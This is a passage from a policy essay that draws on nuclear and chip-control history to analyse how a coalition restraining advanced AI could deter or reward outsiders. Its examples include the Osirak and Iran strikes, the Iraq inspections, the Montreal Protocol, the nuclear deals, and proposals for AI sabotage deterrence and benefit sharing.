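Both effects can be real. Suppose China would have taken 15 years to build a complete chip industry without controls, buying foreign chips in the meantime, but takes 10 years with them. The coalition keeps the best chips from China for those 10 years but loses its leverage five years early. That is worthwhile if the dangerous period falls within the 10 years, but not if it comes later. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore tend to find the case for tight controls stronger, even if they agree with Dassen about substitution.

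The loopholes also matter because a limit that is announced early and enforced late still pushes the target to develop substitutes but delays it much less. China had almost a year to buy Dutch machines, and another year to buy A800s and H800s, when it already knew that it could not rely on foreign suppliers.

### Denying a rival what the members keep

The United States and its allies haven't given up the technology they are withholding. Nvidia keeps designing faster chips, and American companies use them to train better models. The chip controls are therefore a case of denial, and their record only partly applies to a coalition whose members also restrain themselves.

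The coalition's members would lose much more if they also restrained themselves. Nvidia has given up most of one market. If the United States also limited AI training at home, Nvidia would lose orders from its biggest customers, and those customers would lose their main product. The United States' willingness to enforce chip controls is therefore weak evidence that it would enforce a limit on everyone, including itself. Even the current controls, which require a smaller sacrifice, have been hard to sustain, as the decisions on the H20 and H200 show.

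Keeping China two years behind would also achieve more for a policy of competition than for a coalition seeking restraint. A rival that stays two years behind a moving leader reaches any fixed level of capability two years after the leader does, so a coalition trying to keep everyone below a dangerous level would fail after a short delay. The Jerusalem Post's report describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as gaining rapidly on American ones, so even the lead is uncertain. Coalition members that stopped advancing would at least give outsiders less to copy.

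China's resistance may also be a poor guide to how it would respond to other coalitions. As Iacoviello observed, few people expect any change in Chinese policy to end the controls. A coalition that accepted the same limits it demanded could give China a way to get restrictions lifted, and might meet less resistance. But the resistance might be just as strong if China doubted that the members were keeping to the limits.

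The coalition that the MIRI Technical Governance Team has in mind differs from the chip controls most in its membership, which includes both the United States and China. That would bring most of the chip chokepoints and the rare earths under the same group and turn the main customer for smuggled chips into an enforcer. We can't learn from the chip controls whether such a coalition would hold together. They are better evidence about a coalition without China, because its members would face an outsider able to retaliate, make some of its own chips and divide them over who loses the most sales.

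## Preventive strikes and forced disarmament

Sanctions and supply controls can take years to work, and governments that don't want to wait sometimes use force. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran since 1981. The attacks wrecked most of the buildings they hit, but it is much less clear how far they set back the programs. Iraq is also the best example of a country disarmed by a coalition, which used inspectors, sanctions and the threat of more bombing in the 1990s.

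### What the Osirak reactor could produce

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France didn't supply it. That September Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a first step toward an Arab atomic bomb, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

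The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much it could have produced if nobody had intervened, and notes that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
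| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical still, and thought one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

Iraq would also have had to divert the plutonium under observation. Because it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have run between visits. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods and used up fuel so quickly that France would have noticed and stopped supplying it.

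These safeguards weren't perfect. Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, though the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash program to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. So Saddam was willing to break the rules openly once he was desperate enough, but in 1981 he would have had very little material for a bomb.

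Twelve days after Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear sites under safeguards, but imposed no penalty. The United States voted for the resolution and withheld some fighter jets from Israel that summer. Other governments could see that Israel had faced few consequences and that accepting inspectors hadn't protected Iraq.

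### The dispute over delay

Supporters of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. Ford (2005), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, estimates that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least five to ten years, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15. The best argument for a long delay, which Reiter attributes to Jeremy Tamsett, is that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which was much harder. France also declined to rebuild Osirak.

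According to Iraqi sources, however, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in September 1981, after Israel's attack on Osirak. Jafar had been in prison since 1979. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and later put him in charge of a secret weapons program. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

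Those figures are probably rough, because much of this history comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another. One of them, Khidhir Hamza, exaggerated his experiences, according to a former coauthor. But even a fraction of that growth would have been a large expansion. The war with Iran, which lasted for most of the 1980s, gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

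Historians still disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid. Reiter cites evidence that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, while Braut-Hegghammer describes earlier work as directionless. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started secret enrichment anyway once Osirak disappointed him. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, frames the choice as a reactor under safeguards or a hidden enrichment program, and says he would rather have faced the reactor. That seems right to me only if Iraq would not have started the hidden program without the raid.

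A strike can delay a weapons program and still make a bomb more likely. In the earlier example, a program that needed ten years and had a 5% chance each year of ending for other reasons had a 40% chance of ending before it produced a weapon. If a strike adds five years and changes nothing else, that chance rises to 54%. If the strike also makes the government more determined, so that the annual chance drops to 2%, the program has a 26% chance of ending before it produces a weapon. The strike makes a bomb more likely if the annual chance falls below about 3.4%.

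### Syria's hidden reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. American officials later said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, of a type that makes plutonium efficiently. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. President Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, so Israel acted alone.

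Syria never retaliated, possibly because Israel kept quiet about the raid and let President Assad pretend that little had happened. There is also no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor. Syria may not have been able to, because it had a small economy, depended on foreign help and fell into civil war in 2011.

Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor is the strongest case for preventive strikes. Syria had hidden the reactor from the IAEA, so inspectors lost no access because of the attack, and the program seems to have depended on that one building. International action achieved much less. In June 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council, despite opposition from Russia and China, and the Council did nothing.

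### Iran's uranium after the strikes

Iran's program was much larger than Syria's, and its scientists already knew how to enrich uranium. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors had access to all its declared nuclear sites. They estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, notes that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, although the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

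That month the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Israel began bombing on June 13, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

But the strikes also deprived inspectors of most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. On June 12, Iran had told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

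Inspectors' access recovered a little and then worsened. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 they had returned to many of the sites that the strikes hadn't damaged. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this second war also damaged nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

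The IAEA's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but nobody outside Iran has checked Iran's stock since June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in April 2026 that most of it was probably still at Isfahan (Lederer, 2026, *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is at the Isfahan Site*). In November his agency noted regular traffic around the tunnel entrance there. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

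Diplomacy hasn't filled the gap. A memorandum in June 2026 was supposed to end the war, and American officials said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). Within days the United States was striking Iranian missile and radar sites again, according to Sampson's *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (2026). On November 12 President Trump said the United States didn't need a deal.

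The strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear program by keeping it, so far, from openly running its main enrichment plants. It is harder to tell whether they changed Iran's intentions for the worse. An analyst quoted by DW says that parts of the Iranian establishment now openly debate expanding the country's nuclear options. That resembles Iraq after 1981, except that Iraq had to spend a decade trying to make the material Iran already has.

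The war also tested how long the public in an enforcing state would support it. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the November midterm elections, while Trump said he would do it again. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) predicts that opposition from both parties would make another escalation unlikely. Britain, France and Germany joined the United States in demanding inspections, but only two states carried out the bombing.

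### When states attack and when they hold back

*Targeting Nuclear Weapons Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The states most willing to strike are therefore the target's own enemies, which may have little in common with a wider coalition.

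Actual attacks in that period were rare enough to fit the main ones in a table.

| Attack | Setting | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied forces and Norwegian saboteurs on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Second World War | Germany never got a reactor working, though it had invested little in one |
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Iran–Iraq War | Minor damage |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | No active war between them | Iraq began or expanded a secret program |
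| Iraq on Iran's Bushehr plant, 1984–88 | Iran–Iraq War | Construction stalled until Russia took over in the 1990s; Iran began secret enrichment work |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Gulf War | Much of the program survived until inspectors found it |
| United States on an Iraqi factory, 1993 | Dispute over the ceasefire terms | Inspections continued |

In a second article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that attacks had delayed programs in only a modest number of cases. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb and when they exposed a secret facility essential to the program. Syria's reactor fits both conditions, but Iran's program in 2025 fits neither very well. There are so few cases that judging one or two differently would change the overall conclusion.

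The attacks that states considered and rejected may be more useful for thinking about coalitions. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action against China's nuclear program, and Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested a bomb the next year. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged it. The superpowers were willing to work together to press other states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Coe and Vaynman describe, but in both 1963 and 1969, one of them did not want to use force against a large country.

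### Iraq under inspection, 1991 to 2003

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and the oil embargo would stay until it complied. The IAEA took charge of nuclear disarmament, and a new body called UNSCOM handled the rest.

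American planners started the Gulf War with two Iraqi nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty sites, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. The Security Council demanded access, the United States hinted at new strikes, and within weeks Iraq admitted to having an enrichment program.

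Each tool made up for a weakness in the others. Inspectors could find and destroy things that aircraft couldn't see, the embargo limited what Iraq could buy to replace them, and the threat of force made Iraq let the inspectors in. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable uranium that it knew of. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. After the 2003 invasion, the American Duelfer Report found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

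This is a better result than any of the airstrikes achieved, but it took defeating Iraq in a ground war and twelve years of pressure. Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the burden, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian program resigned in protest at the sanctions. A 1999 survey suggested that child deaths had more than doubled. Later surveys found no such rise, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the earlier data. The economic hardship was still real, and the reports of child deaths did a lot to turn opinion against the sanctions.

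The coalition gradually weakened. France stopped patrolling the northern no-fly zone at the end of 1996. In October 1997 France, Russia and China abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban. France and Russia had commercial interests in Iraq, which owed Russia billions of dollars. They also doubted, with some reason, that the pressure would ever end. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Iraq could therefore expect to be punished even if it complied.

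In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq didn't let inspectors back for almost four years. During that time neighboring countries bought Iraqi oil outside the UN's controls, and foreign airlines began flying to Baghdad again. Reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services did further damage by supporting Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies.

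Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council had voted unanimously to give the country a last chance to disarm and American troops had begun gathering nearby. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded two weeks later, without the support of France, Russia or China. The weapons the war was meant to remove no longer existed. The war and its aftermath killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

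Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and couldn't prove it. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still have some. A coalition that disarms an outsider by force therefore needs a way to decide when disarmament is complete, or its members will disagree about whether to stop. Deciding this would be harder with AI models, because a deleted model leaves no physical remains, such as empty shell casings, for an inspector to count.

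### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, applies the idea of preventive attack to AI. They argue that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and harm everyone. They expect that the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from starting such a project.

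Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Responses could escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. They believe the major powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it safer by telling one another what would provoke a response, building large data centers far from cities and allowing some inspection.

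The proposal needs no treaty or coalition, because each rival enforces the limit for its own protection. This avoids second-order free-riding, at least between two powers that both feel directly threatened. But the proposal has drawn a lot of criticism, and much of it fits the record of strikes on nuclear programs.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Nuclear retaliation threatens a loss greater than anything an attacker could win, while sabotage mostly takes away the project itself. Suppose a project is worth 100 to a state and costs 10 to run. If a rival can stop it four times out of five, the expected gain falls to 20, still twice the cost. The rival would have to stop it more than nine times out of ten to bring the expected gain below the cost. A state could also try again after being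 stopped, as Iraq did, and sabotage that damages computers may not reach a copy of the model stored elsewhere.

Detection is another problem. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Dangerous projects would probably be rare, so most alarms could be false even if intelligence agencies were usually right. If one large AI project in a hundred were a bid for superintelligence, and agencies recognized 90% of those but also raised a false alarm over 5% of the harmless ones, only about 15% of their alarms would be real. American planners knew of only two of more than twenty Iraqi nuclear targets. A nuclear program is in some ways easier to recognize than a training run, because companies build data centers for many ordinary purposes.

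The red line is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the point at which AI systems can improve AI largely by themselves, but a developer would approach that point gradually. David Abecassis of the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that deterrence would need a clearer line, drawn early enough to leave rivals time to respond. But an earlier line forbids more harmless work, and a state is less likely to risk a war to enforce it.

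The danger of escalation is greater than in any of the nuclear cases because the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have. A government that expects sabotage also has reason to hide and disperse its computers, as Iraq and Iran did with their nuclear sites after 1981, and this would make detection harder over time.

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines, and that large AI projects involve too many people and too much equipment to hide easily from a determined intelligence service. This is plausible for the biggest projects today. The threat of attack would probably work better alongside inspections than as a replacement for them, since a state that can show it isn't trying to build superintelligence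 gives its rivals less reason to attack.

Mistaken attacks would be more likely with more powers involved. If each of two rivals has a 2% chance each year of wrongly sabotaging the other, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 4% a year. Five powers form twenty attacker-and-target pairs, and if each pair carries the same risk independently, the chance rises to about 33%. Weaker states could hardly threaten an American or Chinese project, so they would have to rely on a great power to act for them.

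## Offering outsiders a share of the benefits

Besides making it worse to stay out, a coalition can make it better to join, which raises B in the participation condition. But an outsider will discount the offer if it doubts that the coalition will deliver, or if it expects to get the same thing without accepting any limits. Let d be the chance that it receives the benefit if it joins, and s the chance that it receives the benefit anyway if it stays out. It then joins if

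G < p × P + (d − s) × B

Suppose an outsider would gain 10 by going ahead with a technology but expects penalties worth 4, so staying out of the coalition is worth 6. Joining would bring a benefit worth 8. If the benefit is certain and only members get it, the outsider does better by joining. If it sees only a 70% chance that the coalition will deliver, joining is worth 5.6 and it stays out. It also stays out if it is 90% sure of delivery but sees a 20% chance that the coalition will relent and share the benefit anyway, as nuclear suppliers did with India in 2008, because joining is then worth 7.2 and staying out is worth 7.6.

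### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty's 198 parties include every member of the United Nations. They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

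The treaty combined a penalty with rewards. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from non-members. A country that hadn't joined could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Barrett modeled this kind of minimum participation clause.

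Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay the cuts for ten years. China and India still stayed out. They expected to need many more refrigerators and didn't want to pay extra to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

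The fund pays the extra cost of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. The treaty acknowledges that poor countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on this help, which gives them grounds to slow down if the money stops. The grace period and the fund helped meet the participation condition by lowering what a poor country gained by staying out, and the trade ban helped by raising what it lost.

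The sums are small. In 2023, members agreed to put just under $1 billion into the fund over three years, its largest replenishment ever, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The treaty's technical experts had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, so even this popular fund will get about half of what they recommended. For comparison, the American campaign against Iran in 2026 added more than 50 times as much to US defense costs.

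Countries could afford restraint because the chemicals had good substitutes. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it long-term benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country made cuts. A country in that position has a negative G and needs neither a penalty nor a reward to make the cuts. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty has achieved less where substitutes are missing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because there is no effective alternative.

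The same pattern appears in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty to HFCs, coolants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets while work on alternatives sped up. The fund approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries, or about $2 million each.

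Members can also catch some violations by sampling the air, although this method can't detect a secret AI project. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

A coalition that limited AI could also offer outsiders less powerful or better-tested models as a substitute. This might satisfy a government that wants better medicine or cheaper software, but it would do little for one that wants superiority over a rival, because a weaker system wouldn't provide it.

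### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

The nuclear bargain offered outsiders something much closer to the restricted technology itself. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised not to use them for weapons. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty later recognized an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to help one another use it. Many governments interpreted this right to include enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

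This kind of reward can raise G along with B, because engineers who learn to run a reactor also learn things useful for building a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported that countries were also more likely to seek weapons if the IAEA had given them technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment.

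Nicholas Miller, who also found that sanctions deter new weapons programs, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, Miller counts only five that had begun an energy program first, and only one of those, Argentina, had a power reactor running. Another 28 countries had energy programs and never pursued a weapon. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction did start weapons programs more often (0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries), but they were also richer and more industrialized. After adjusting for this, Miller found no clear difference, though weapons programs are so rare that the data can't rule out a modest effect.

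Energy programs also had political drawbacks for a government that wanted a bomb:

| Countries seeking nuclear weapons | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence underestimated the program | 14.8% of assessments | 51.5% of assessments |
| Faced US nonproliferation sanctions | 29% of years | 8.9% of years |

The figures on intelligence come only from declassified assessments, which may not be typical. But it makes sense that a country buying reactors from foreign firms attracts more attention than one that builds in secret.

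Energy programs also make countries dependent on foreign fuel. In 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear program, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy program, but it became so reliant on American technology that building a bomb would have crippled its energy plans.

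Fuhrmann and Miller measured partly different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including ones that led to training or research reactors but never to a power plant, while Miller counted power reactors, which need fuel for decades. Together, their results suggest that knowledge is a risky reward because the recipient keeps it after breaking the agreement, and that a steady supply is safer because the supplier can stop it. Fuhrmann's result may also arise partly because governments that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help to get closer to one.

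*The Right Tool for the Job*, a working paper by Petrovics, provides some further support for lasting cooperation. It counts how often countries with active weapons programs closed or scaled back enrichment and reprocessing plants in the following year. They did so in about 12% of cases with a nuclear cooperation agreement and 5% without one. Defense agreements were associated with a similar difference, but foreign aid was associated with fewer reductions. These are simple frequencies, and a government already losing interest in a bomb probably finds it easier to get an agreement. Still, aid is usually easier to replace than a defense partner, so it makes sense that aid would lead to less restraint.

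### North Korea, Libya and Iran

Governments have also bargained directly with states that already had nuclear programs. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes three of the main deals. It argues for combining sanctions with incentives and harshly criticizes the Trump administration's first term, but the basic facts of the deals are not in much dispute.

| Deal | What the state gave up | What it was promised | What it received | How the deal ended |
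|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | Fuel oil, two power reactors, steps toward diplomatic relations | Oil, often late; reactors barely begun | Collapsed in 2002–03 over secret enrichment |
| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear and chemical weapons programs, longer-range missiles | An end to sanctions and isolation | Trade, investment and diplomatic relations | Kept, but NATO helped overthrow the government in 2011 |
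| Iran, 2015 | 98% of its enriched uranium, two thirds of its operating centrifuges | An end to nuclear-related sanctions | Most of the relief, for about two years | The United States left in 2018 |

In the North Korean case, both sides had reason to complain. North Korea stopped making plutonium and abandoned work on two larger reactors, but it secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The United States fell behind on oil deliveries, partly because of opposition in Congress. The promised power reactors were the main benefit for North Korea and had a target date of 2003, but workers only began pouring concrete in 2002. A government that has to wait eight years for the largest part of its reward has time to doubt that it will come and to prepare an alternative. The deal still delayed North Korea's plutonium program, which sanctions have not done since.

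After Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its weapons programs, inspectors confirmed that they were gone, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, NATO intervened, and rebels killed him. The intervention had nothing to do with the 2003 agreement, and no government had promised to protect him from a revolt. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless said that the West had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Other governments considering disarmament could draw the same conclusion.

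Iran kept to its limits for three years, as a dozen IAEA reports confirmed, but the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions. The agreement protected the other parties against Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran against a breach by them. Under a "snapback" procedure, any of them could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so no friend of Iran could block the penalty. A government that withdrew the benefits faced no equivalent penalty. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback in 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

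The deals with North Korea and Iran depended heavily on what one government would do after its next election. The Multilateral Fund is sturdier because many countries pay into it and a joint committee spends the money. It also pays all poor members under the same rules, whereas a deal with one troublesome state may encourage others to make trouble. Millar and colleagues quote Leon Sigal's remark that North Korea often "floats concessions on a tide of threats".

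### Sharing chips, models or revenue

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe adapted Eisenhower's idea to AI. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would commit to regulate their own most advanced AI, to share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Because they control the chip supply, they could offer other countries chips or withhold them. The plan has the same basic parts as the Montreal Protocol and, unlike the existing chip controls, would also limit its members.

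Other proposals concentrate on what to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to share the money, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund to help poorer countries with computing power and training. These schemes could do a lot of good, but they encourage restraint only if countries that refuse it get less.

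The nuclear record suggests judging each benefit by whether the coalition can take it back and whether it helps the recipient build what the coalition wants to prevent.

| Benefit | Can the coalition withdraw it? | Could it help a forbidden project? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the recipient | Only future shipments | Yes, directly |
| Remote use of chips held elsewhere | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the operator checks what they run |
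| A copy of a model | No | Yes, and the recipient can modify it |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Somewhat, since its answers can help train other models |
| A share of revenue | Only future payments | Indirectly, because money can buy anything |

Remote computing and online access to models are most like reactor fuel, because they are useful every day and the supplier can stop providing them. Shipped chips and copied models are more like the reactor designs and training provided under Atoms for Peace, because the recipient keeps them whatever happens later.

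A benefit is worth less to the recipient if the coalition can easily cut it off in an unrelated dispute. The repeated changes in American policy on chip sales would worry any government whose hospitals and ministries ran on American computers. The IAEA has dealt with a similar fear by keeping a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from the reserve if its usual suppliers cut it off for political reasons. An AI coalition could set aside computing power under similar rules and put it under a body that no single member controls.

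The reward must also be hard for outsiders to get elsewhere. If a rival power gives away models nearly as good as the coalition's, both B and the coalition's leverage shrink.

### Making a powerful state's promises believable

A promise to share becomes harder to believe as the state making it grows stronger. If the coalition's leading member gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all its rivals combined, it no longer needs the outsiders' cooperation, and they can no longer punish it for breaking its word. An outsider that expects this has reason to keep its own program going.

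In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the closely related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a technological advantage to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. They use "restraint" to mean this narrower promise, which would still let the United States build the technology.

In this model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it (m) as it would gain by using its advantage (V). If it would gain 100 and lose 60 in reputation, it comes out 40 ahead by breaking its word. Suppose it instead spends 60 in advance to show good faith. That money is gone whatever it does next, so it ends up with 40 if it attacks and −60 if it holds back, and it still attacks. An aggressive state would therefore make the same gesture as a peaceful one, and rivals would learn nothing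 from it. Intentions can also change with a new government, or with the experience of having so much power.

Patell and Guest have a higher opinion of deposits that a state loses only if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit can stay there indefinitely because the chips remain useful in the meantime. But the deposit has to be enormous to matter, and AI-driven growth could later make it look small. A state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also take the chips back by force, so Patell and Guest suggest that the host destroy them as soon as it detects an attack.

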